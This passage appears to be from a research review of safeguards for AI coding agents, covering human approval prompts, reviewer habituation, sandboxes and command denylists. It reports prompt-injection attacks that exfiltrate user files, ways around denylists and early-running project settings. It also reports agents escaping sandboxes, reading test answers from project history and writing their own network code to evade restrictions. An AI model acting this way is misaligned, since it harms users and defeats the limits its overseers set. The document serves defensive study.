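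These cases are common among the tools that agents use. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools from 20 servers and labelled 203 of them as able to change something. They classed 115 of those (57%) as irreversible. The labels are drafts, and when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, just over half of the ratings matched. Where the ratings differed, the reviewer usually chose the more serious category, so the catalogue may understate how much is hard to undo.

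One response is to delay outside actions too. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's messages and other outgoing requests in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself. Because the message is held, the system can trace it back to the log before anything is sent. In tests on 45 workflows designed to end in a violation, Cordon stopped every one before the harmful step took effect, while the researchers' versions of existing defences stopped 14.

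The outbox only delays the point after which a message can't be taken back. Once Cordon releases the message, it can only keep a record and help with repairs. Many tasks also need a reply before they can continue. An agent arranging a meeting, for example, has to send its first email before the meeting is arranged.

Another option is to let the agent act alone when an action is reversible and ask a person when it isn't. Waghmare and Sufi built a gate that follows this rule and replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs through it. In the harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed just one of those requests. The recordings came from simulated office, banking and customer-service work, in which agents rarely edited private files. Being able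 to undo changes therefore removes many requests for a programmer, but it may remove very few for someone whose agent mostly sends messages and makes bookings.

### Does the reviewer get tired too?

A final review has advantages over a series of prompts because the reviewer sees what happened, can test the result, and doesn't keep the agent waiting. But the set of changes may be very large. In the Linux kernel test, the session ended with more than 100,000 files to commit, too many for anyone to check one by one.

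The best evidence on fatigue comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents. They completed 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, and the approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period.

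This looks like declining attention, and Yu and colleagues favour that explanation. But they could not measure whether the agents' code had improved, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. Even in the later half, most reviews did not end in approval, so these reviewers were not automatically approving everything.

Other evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. That suggests reviewers made an effort, though the AI code may also have needed more correction. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of code repositories in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review at all. One programmer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) called reviewing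 5,000 lines of AI code afterwards "miserable". Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished, and 42.1% said they sometimes skip or only partly read the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

Even an attentive reviewer can miss a problem in finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave people tasks in which the agent's output contained a defect that caused no visible error, such as a billing program that handled refunds wrongly. Participants fixed the defect in 27.8% of cases in the first round and 51.4% in the second, so they improved with practice rather than tiring. In the remaining cases, they missed the defect or failed to fix it.

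Reviewing the work in stages might help. The checkpoints that Zhou and colleagues tested came too late to prevent permanent harm, but if the agent worked on a staged copy, they would come before any change to a file became permanent. YoloFS already records each command's changes separately, so a user could review them in small groups, but nobody has yet tested whether people catch more harmful changes that way.

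## Do people catch the dangerous request?

Researchers have tested whether people catch harmful actions when an agent asks for approval one action at a time, by mixing harmful requests in with harmless ones and counting the refusals. Paid testers refused about 14% of dangerous commands in one experiment, while people with no software background refused about 60% of unwanted actions in another. The experiments differed in how often a bad request appeared, how the prompt described it and what people thought their job was, so comparing them helps show when asking a person works.

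### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

For the larger experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They signed up for a coding study and worked in an environment built for it, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text had changed.

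The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier would have allowed. By subtraction, both caught the same 137 commands, and neither caught 110.

Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their usual rate, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but they refused only six. These commands seem to have been harder for people too. Anthropic did not publish them, though, so outsiders can't check why.

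Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same person as they tire. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts, the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Anthropic did not report the size of each group or how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command.

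Fatigue can't be the main explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing people fewer prompts might keep the share they catch nearer to 17% than to 5%, but 17% is still a poor result.

### The testers had nothing to lose

The 13.6% catch rate probably understates how often programmers catch dangerous commands on their own machines. A programmer who approves the wrong command at work may lose a week's code or have to explain an outage to an employer, but the testers risked neither. Someone who sees a destructive command in a throwaway environment may reasonably decide that it doesn't matter or that it's part of the exercise. Refusing it might also have seemed likely to delay the task the testers were there to finish.

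Other features of the design should have helped the testers. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous. The testers' rate would also have to be more than six times higher to match the classifier's, so a lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

It is less clear how much the testers knew. The article calls them professional testers, but the caption on Anthropic's chart of the results calls them paid developers. The difference matters because developers are more likely to understand a shell command.

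Anthropic also had an interest in the result, as it did in its other August tests. It does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in these sessions, or how many the testers refused, so outsiders can't tell how much of the classifier's lead came from blocking more commands overall.

The task also suited the classifier because the dangerous command replaced whatever the agent had really proposed, so it presumably had little to do with the tester's request. The classifier therefore seldom had to decide whether a vague request covered a risky action, a judgment on which Ji and colleagues found it did no better than chance. The experiment is good evidence that busy people overlook dangerous commands, but it does not measure how well they judge whether an action is what they wanted.

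### Why an approval rate proves little

Before this experiment, the usual evidence against confirmation prompts was how often people approve them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that the high rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex.

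Reviewers may be careless, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of it. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful reviewer catches nine of the ten and refuses 1% of the harmless ones by mistake. A careless reviewer catches one and refuses 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps out of impatience or because they would have done the job differently. The careful reviewer then approves about 98% of all prompts, and the careless one about 97%.

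| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused (of 10) | Harmless prompts refused (of 990) | Prompts approved (of 1,000) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 | 10 | 981 | 98.1% |
| Careless | 1 | 30 | 969 | 96.9% |

The careless reviewer has the lower approval rate, and catching a second dangerous prompt would lower it only to 96.8%. When one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by just one percentage point. How often someone refuses harmless requests can easily affect the rate more. One in a hundred is a guess, but a plausible one, since OpenAI's automatic reviewer refused seven of 720 requests to leave Codex's sandbox.

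An approval rate would be more informative if dangerous requests were common. If one prompt in ten were dangerous, a person who approved 97% of all prompts would refuse only 3%, and so would let through at least 70% of the dangerous ones. Nobody has published the real proportion of dangerous prompts for Claude Code. Researchers can find out what people catch only by including requests they already know are bad, as Anthropic's experiment did.

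The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users might have become less careful, but the models also changed over the same months, and some people moved to auto mode and stopped answering routine prompts. The users who still approved actions by hand in August may have differed from those who did so in March.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests, so they do not approve everything they are shown. Plans are easier to judge than commands because they are written in ordinary language. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users read plans. It does not show that they would spot a harmful step in one, because many rejections are probably requests for a different approach and unrelated to danger.

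According to Anthropic, experienced users let an agent act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. Interrupting can stop an agent that drifts off task over several minutes, but it helps little against a single command that deletes a folder in a second.

### Yan's simulated day

People caught about 60% of unwanted actions in Yan's study, which compared three ways of giving permission. In August 2026, Yan recruited American adults who did not work in the software industry and paid each $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. After exclusions, 113 people remained.

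Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day as it sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and wrapped up their travel plans. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget nobody had mentioned. The screen described every action in a plain sentence that included the amount, the recipient or the data involved.

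Thirty-four participants approved or denied each of the 18 actions. Another 44 decided only on the ten actions that a model had referred to them, which included all seven overreaching ones. The remaining 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and private information. The assistant then followed their rules and prompted them only when the rule was "ask", an average of 10.9 times.

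People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Those who answered only the prompts the model referred to them blocked 53.9%. Those who wrote their own rules blocked 39.6%, even though they had the most ways to stop an action. The table shows how often people in each group approved the overreaching actions when a prompt appeared.

| Overreaching action | Approved every action separately | Answered prompts chosen by a model | Wrote their own rules |
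|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
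| All prompts about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving those decisions for later. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group (seven for each of 35 people), the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 produced a prompt, and people approved 133 of them. So a person had just approved about nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

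Private information is the clearest case. Nothing the user had requested required the assistant to look at private data, so a "never" rule would have blocked both attempts without interfering with the work. Ten people chose "never". Another 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 resulting prompts. "Ask" was a sensible choice because people couldn't know in advance that "never" wouldn't interfere, but it protected them only if they were willing to refuse later.

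People failed to catch many dangerous requests, even where they had earlier sounded firm. Before the day began, participants answered questions about what an assistant should do in similar situations. The people who wrote rules later received 56 prompts for overreaching actions of a kind they had said it should never take, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the details, which supporters of prompts want people to be able to do. Others may have found it easier to agree.

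It is unclear why rule-writers approved so much more than people who had no rules. The most cautious rule-writers may have chosen "never", so they weren't asked about actions they would probably have refused. That can't explain the whole gap, because even counting the actions that rules blocked, 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead among rule-writers, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Writing rules may have made participants more trusting, but Yan did not collect their reasons. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including those with weaker protection.

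Yan worked alone, and each group was small. The participants had no real money or messages at risk. After the first stage, Yan recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules, to bring its size closer to the others, so recruitment was not fully random. Among the 94 people from the randomised stage, rule-writers still blocked less than those who decided on every action, by 25 percentage points compared with 20 in the full sample, but only 16 of the 94 had written rules. After Yan corrected for making several comparisons, rule-writers still differed reliably from people who decided on every action, but their difference from the model's selection was no longer reliable.

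The refusal rate also depends on how Yan defines overreach. The definition includes the call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved and many people would thank an assistant for making. Without that call, people who decided on every action refused 68% of the other overreaching actions. Someone who refused the lounge pass may also have thought $25 was too much. Yan's method counts that refusal as catching overreach, whether or not the person noticed that nobody had asked for the pass.

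### Why 60% in one study and 14% in the other

The people without software backgrounds did better, so expertise does not explain the difference. Several features of Yan's study made bad requests easier to catch.

Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so a participant who had just refused travel insurance had good reason to look closely at the lounge pass. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command in a whole session, after a run of harmless prompts.

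Yan's prompts, such as "Read your private messages," were also easy for anyone to understand, whereas users have to work out what a shell command does. Some of the accidents that Zhong and colleagues collected followed prompts that gave the user too little information to judge the request.

People in the two studies also had to recognise different things. Yan's participants needed only to remember what the assistant was supposed to be doing, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise that a command was technically dangerous. But the harm in Anthropic's study was meant to be obvious, whereas some of the overreaching actions in Yan's study were minor or even welcome.

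Session length probably matters less. Yan's participants had at most 18 decisions, and those who made all of them took an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per decision, while some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50 prompts. But testers who saw the dangerous command early did only slightly better than average, so a shorter session would not have brought them close to 60%.

People's role may matter more than any of this. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", and asked them to answer carefully. They had also just answered questions about assistants that buy, publish, delete or read things without being asked, which must have made them think of that possibility. Anthropic's testers were there to code, and the prompts interrupted them.

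Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. Everyday work with a coding agent is closer to Anthropic's version in most respects, except that programmers care about their own files. A 60% catch rate is too high an estimate for someone answering shell prompts in the middle of another task, and 14% is too low for someone asked a few times a day, in plain words, about a payment or a deletion.

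Yan's figures also show that Claude Code's approval rates tell us little about whether people catch bad requests. People who decided on every action refused 60% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the necessary ones. If they behaved the same way when only one request in a hundred was bad, they would approve about 94% of prompts, close to the rate Anthropic reported in March. They would probably catch a smaller share of bad requests when those were rare, but we couldn't tell that from the approval rate.

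### Telling people more before they decide

Another experiment kept the share of bad requests fixed and changed what people saw. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all correct, but the file contains the raw rows rather than only the totals.

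The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each 12 requests, half of them malicious. They divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
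| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With a short description, people approved more than half of the malicious requests, even though every second request was malicious. Seeing bad requests often therefore does little to help people catch them if the prompt leaves out the reason to refuse. Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. Approval of malicious requests was about eight points lower still when the prompt stated the effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. With only 20 people per version, that difference could be due to chance.

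The statement also made no difference in the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 malicious requests whether they read the log or the statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

People took about twice as long to decide with the better prompts, found the work more demanding, and refused more harmless requests. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour, and a programmer who gets dozens a day is unlikely to give each one that much time. Many people already look at only part of a request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a third of practitioners said they check the file it names, and a quarter said they focus on the command or title. Someone who checked only the file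 name would have sent the auditor the raw invoices.

The accuracy of a statement of the effect also depends on the software that writes it, in this case a monitor that traces which files the agent used to make other files. In a separate test, the monitor correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. If it misses a connection, the person reads a summary that looks accurate but omits the important fact. The researchers propose testing whether people notice wrong summaries, and they expect habituation to become the main danger when malicious requests are rare.

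### What research on older warnings found

Psychologists call it habituation when a response weakens as the same stimulus repeats. Security researchers were studying habituation, and inattention to permission requests in general, long before anyone had to supervise an AI agent.

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions when the user installed it, and the user could then continue or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues examined whether people paid attention to the list and understood it. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported that 17% of participants in their laboratory experiment looked at the permissions during an installation, while another 42% did not know permissions existed.

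Browser warnings gave more encouraging results. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to real users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's security certificate, which is meant to prove that the connection is private and the site genuine. But they continued past 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings, according to a summary by the security company Bitdefender.

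People do not ignore every warning, and they can respond very differently to two warnings about the same kind of problem. These figures are stronger evidence about behaviour than a laboratory study because they come from ordinary browsing, where people had something to lose. But continuing past a certificate warning was not always a mistake, because these warnings also appear on harmless sites with faulty settings.

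*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) provides the clearest evidence that people catch fewer dangerous requests over time. Participants installed and rated three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Some apps asked for permissions that the participants later rated as very worrying. At the start, people refused 87% of these risky apps. Among those who always saw the same warning, the rate fell to 55% by the end. They saw fewer than five warnings a day, about a third of them for risky apps, so attention can fade even with far fewer prompts than a coding agent produces.

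Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so some participants may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Users of agents can learn the same thing. A programmer who has approved 200 commands without any harm can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too, and will nearly always be right.

People can also stop paying attention to a warning they have never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman in an online experiment. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, while others saw it after the fifteenth, having already dismissed 14 routine notices about their score. The second group paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notices. To check whether people were just tired, the researchers showed some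 of them an unfamiliar picture of a duck instead, and concluded that fatigue did not explain the effect.

Something very similar happened to Anthropic's testers. The dangerous command appeared in the same box, with the same buttons, as the routine commands they had been approving. This also helps explain why the rate was low even early in a session, because anyone who had used a coding agent before would already have had the habit.

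### Which remedies worked

Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. At the end of the three-week experiment, participants whose warnings looked different each time still refused 76% of risky apps, compared with 55% for those who saw a fixed design. People also paid more attention after a day or more without warnings, but these breaks did not stop the decline over the three weeks.

When Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice more prominent, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. But a harness usually can't determine which answer is right, and highlighting "deny" on every prompt would teach people to ignore the highlighting.

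The research on routine notices suggests reserving a distinctive design for the few requests that matter. A harness could show ordinary commands in a small box, and use a full screen to explain in plain words what a payment or database deletion would do. People seem ready to treat such requests differently, as 76.6% of practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But a script that wipes a folder would still appear in the small box unless the harness detected what it did.

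Showing people fewer harmless prompts should also help, since they learn from these prompts to always say yes. Yan suggests that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to one recipient, the system could offer a rule allowing messages to that recipient only. Hossain and colleagues would let software block the violations it can prove and ask a person when evidence is missing. When they let their monitor block actions without asking anyone, two small models carried out a harmful action in 6 and 7 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52 and 58. The models also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

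None of the three agent studies tested whether changing the appearance of prompts, or reserving a special design for dangerous ones, helps people who use an agent every day. The experiment on phone apps gives some reason to expect an improvement, but even with its best design, people accepted about a quarter of the risky apps after three weeks.

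## Do the limits hold?

A limit enforced outside the model works even when nobody reads the approval prompts, but only against the actions it covers. Limits on files, networks and credentials tend to fail where someone left an opening or approved an exception. Lists of forbidden commands fail much more easily, because an agent can usually get the same result with a command that isn't on the list.

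### What agents damaged in 290 reports

The fullest evidence on failures is a set of 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied before they built YoloFS. The reports describe coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Users filed 205 of them as GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). They covered 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

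The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage. They first labelled the causes and effects in 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined their definitions.

Agents overwrote files in 44% of the incidents and attacks, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. One agent, asked to reorganise a folder, deleted years of teaching materials that it should have archived.

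Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases ended in a loss that nobody could recover (23% total, 17% partial). Another 29% took considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. In about two thirds of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Most users noticed the damage at once, but 10% found out later and 8% remained unaware, typically because a secret had leaked silently.

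### What went wrong in the harness

Zhong and colleagues traced the causes to the model, the harness and the user. Many reports had more than one cause, so the counts in the table overlap.

| Source of the problem | Reports | Causes, with the number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147); rigid policies (130) |
| Model | 168 | Wrong actions (130); instructions not followed (56); prompt injection (21) |
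| User | 105 | Approving everything automatically (80); prompts that gave too little information (31) |

The 147 failed safeguards had three main problems, which overlap. In 77 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in tools but not the shell, so an agent refused a file through a built-in tool could still open it through the shell.

The operating system can close that gap. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's sandbox is on, it adds the user's file rules to its own limits, so those rules also apply to shell commands. But a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop the built-in reading tool, so the user needs a permission rule as well.

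In 52 reports, the harness relied on a filter that checked a command's text and missed its effect. Developers have put a lot of work into these filters. The one in VS Code's Copilot has 122 default rules and 5,600 lines of code. But a filter can still miss alternatives to a blocked command, and it can allow a familiar command that does something unusual because of its options or the files it reads. Attackers have written files and run their own code using commands that a harness classified as safe.

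In the other 41 reports, the sandbox was too restrictive for the work, allowed harmful actions inside it, or both. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, while others let the agent delete any project file it could write to, or leak a credential the user had shared with the sandbox. Claude Cowork's virtual machine is a strong enclosure, but the folder the user chooses is inside it. One Cowork user lost 110 legal documents when the agent copied empty placeholders for them and then deleted the originals.

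The rigid policies in 130 reports had a similar problem, because they stayed the same while the agent's needs changed. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor all let the agent write anywhere in the project by default, and agents used that access to overwrite credential files, change the editor's security settings and discard uncommitted work. Stricter policies could fail when users switched them off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

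Zhong and colleagues conclude that fixed policies set in advance don't suit agents. The Cursor case also supports a narrower point. The protection worked until the user removed all of it to permit one small job. Permission to delete only the duplicates would have left the rest of the project protected.

### What public reports leave out

These figures show how limits fail, but not how often. People rarely file a bug report when a sandbox correctly blocks a deletion, so the 290 reports contain failures and almost none of the successes. If a limit stopped 99 of 100 harmful actions, only the one it missed would appear in the collection.

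The harness's high count is also partly due to what people report. The collection includes 132 weaknesses and demonstrated attacks, and reports of weaknesses usually describe a safeguard. A few reports are about the harness asking too often, for instance by prompting again for commands the user had already approved. The counts are also not a ranking of the products. Claude Code may have the most reports because it has many users and a busy public page for reporting problems.

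In many cases there was no strong limit to test. OpenCode had no sandbox, and the sandboxes in Claude Code, Gemini and Copilot were off by default. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to act without approval. If an agent deletes a home directory under those conditions, the incident shows that the directory needed protection, but it gives little evidence about whether a sandbox would have protected it.

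### Forbidding a command or removing its effect

The reports support a distinction between two types of rule that users often treat as the same. A denylist blocks particular commands but leaves other ways to produce the same effects. A limit on files, network addresses or credentials blocks the effect itself, whichever program attempts it. Anthropic makes the same point about Claude Code's sandbox, whose boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

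Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how well command denylists block the operations they target. They collected 1,709 lists, containing 13,332 rules for Claude Code, OpenCode and Codex, from programmers' public GitHub projects. They considered seven file operations, such as reading, deleting and copying, and assumed that a list was meant to block an operation if it blocked at least one command that performs it. A language model then proposed other commands that might do the same thing. Chen and Lin ran each one on marked test files in a sandbox and counted it only if it had the expected effect.

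Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it missed at least one command. Lists from the most popular projects did better for some operations, but there were only 11 of them, and more than 44% still missed at least one command for every operation.

Lengthening the lists of blocked commands would not help much. To block file reading completely on a standard Debian Linux system, the average list would have needed 217 more commands, and installing a new program could add another command to block. Some operations were easier to block, such as changing a file's permissions, which would have taken about three more commands.

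Programmers were more likely to miss obscure commands, probably because they didn't know them. They also left out commands with several uses, perhaps deliberately, since banning them would have blocked ordinary work too. But the short help pages for the missing commands usually described the ability that the list was meant to block.

Even specialists can leave gaps in the limits they write. Chen and Lin found a gap in the built-in list that Claude Code's auto mode uses to decide which broad allow rules to suspend, and they reported it to Anthropic.

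Their test shows that there are ways around a denylist, but not that an agent will use them. They assume an attacker who knows the list and controls what the agent tries to run. An overeager agent may stop when a command is refused, so a denylist can still prevent many accidents. The researchers may also have misread what some programmers wanted to block. But their model found only some of the alternatives, and they did not test network commands, so the true number of gaps is probably higher.

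Limits on effects are easier to get right because a machine has far fewer folders worth protecting than commands that can damage them. But someone still has to choose the right effect to limit and make sure the limit is in force in time. Anthropic has disclosed one failure at each of these steps.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

When a user opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported several flaws to Anthropic, three of which let code run before the user had agreed. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking, and those settings could start a program. Someone who downloaded a stranger's project just to review it could run the stranger's code by opening it.

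The security company Check Point, whose researchers found some of these flaws, pointed out that a project's settings could override the warnings meant to get the user's consent. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates one of the flaws 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Anthropic fixed that flaw in version 1.0.111, and users with automatic updates received the fix.

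Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the folder before it reads or runs anything in the project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are on the user's own machine.

Strictly speaking, the safeguard that failed here was a confirmation prompt, which appeared too late. Claude Code's sandbox would not have confined the stranger's code, because hooks and add-on servers run outside the sandbox. A container or virtual machine around the whole agent would have confined it, regardless of the order in which Claude Code read its settings.

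### Data that left through an approved address

Anthropic said of the other failure, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Claude Cowork's sandbox, a virtual machine, let the agent contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs in order to work. Outside researchers showed that a document with hidden instructions could lead Claude to send other files from the user's folder to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy that checked destinations let the files through because the address was approved.

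The security company PromptArmor demonstrated the attack within days of Cowork's launch, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. It worked even against Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, without anyone having to approve anything. Apostol (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that the attack extended an earlier flaw in Claude that Anthropic had not yet fixed.

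The list failed because approving an address permits everything the agent can do there, including the function that caused the harm. Like a denylist of commands, an allowlist of addresses can restrict what is easy to list and still leave the harmful effect possible.

Anthropic fixed this by checking which account a request belongs to as well as where it is going. A new proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that Cowork session, so requests made on behalf of any other account fail. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those sent by other customers' programs.

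This works because Anthropic knows its own service and issues the tokens for it. A user who approves someone else's website usually has no such check. Claude Code's sandbox proxy allows or blocks requests based on the hostname and, by default, does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish downloads from uploads. Anthropic warns that approving broad domains can let data leave the sandbox, and that a program inside may be able to disguise its destination. Companies that need more certainty can install their own proxy to inspect the traffic.

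### When a blocked command runs again outside the sandbox

Users can also undo a working limit themselves, often without realising how much access they are granting. When a harness offers to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, it replaces the limit with a prompt, and approving it allows much more than the action that failed. A build may have needed to write to only one protected folder, but outside the sandbox the build and any malicious dependency in it can write to any file the user can and connect to any address. It would be safer to add the folder to the sandbox's allowlist and rerun the command inside it, as Anthropic recommends when a tool needs to write to a particular place.

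In Claude Code, the approval mode determines who decides about the rerun.

| Approval mode | What happens when Claude asks to rerun a command outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual approval, or automatic approval of edits only | The user gets a prompt |
| Auto mode | The action classifier decides |
| Bypass mode | The command runs without a prompt |
| "Don't ask" mode | Claude Code refuses |

If the user has already set an allow rule for a command, that rule also approves running it outside the sandbox, so the agent can do so without asking. Someone who wrote the rule to avoid being asked about routine builds may not have meant to exempt those builds from every limit on files and network access.

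Codex works in a similar way, so it asked the user about all 11 destructive commands in the YoloFS tests. Each prompt contained the command but nothing about the files it would destroy, so Zhong and colleagues did not count these cases as harm prevented. In a separate test, Codex offered to stop asking about a simple text replacement, but the rule it proposed would have allowed the same program to edit any file.

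Some people write even broader rules. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command that starts Python, a language in which a short script can do nearly anything the user can. One person's settings let Codex start a second copy of itself in bypass mode.

A user can keep the limit absolute by turning off reruns outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, this is strict sandbox mode. *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the manual for a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, describes the same choice. By default, the agent can ask to run a command outside the sandbox. If the user changes the setting, such a command fails unless someone has exempted it in advance. But exempting a script in the project folder may let the agent rewrite the script and then run it without limits.

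Strict mode alone doesn't guarantee a sandbox. If Claude Code can't start one, for example because a component is missing, it runs commands without a sandbox by default. This breaks the rule that security systems should fail closed. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could also turn reruns back on after the user had turned them off in their personal settings, so a stranger's project could override the user's choice.

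Asking for approval only when an agent tries to cross a limit produces far fewer prompts than asking before every action. But Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts do not make approval a reliable limit.

### Do abler models find more ways out?

All these gaps matter more if agents become better at finding them. Anthropic argues that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and look up the answers to a coding test in the project's history. In both cases the model was trying to finish its work and was not under attack.

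Others have reported similar behaviour. One of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describes Claude Code getting past a denylist of paths, a sandbox and a block in the operating system's kernel to complete a task. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model looked for its own way to reach the internet after its sandbox's approved connection failed.

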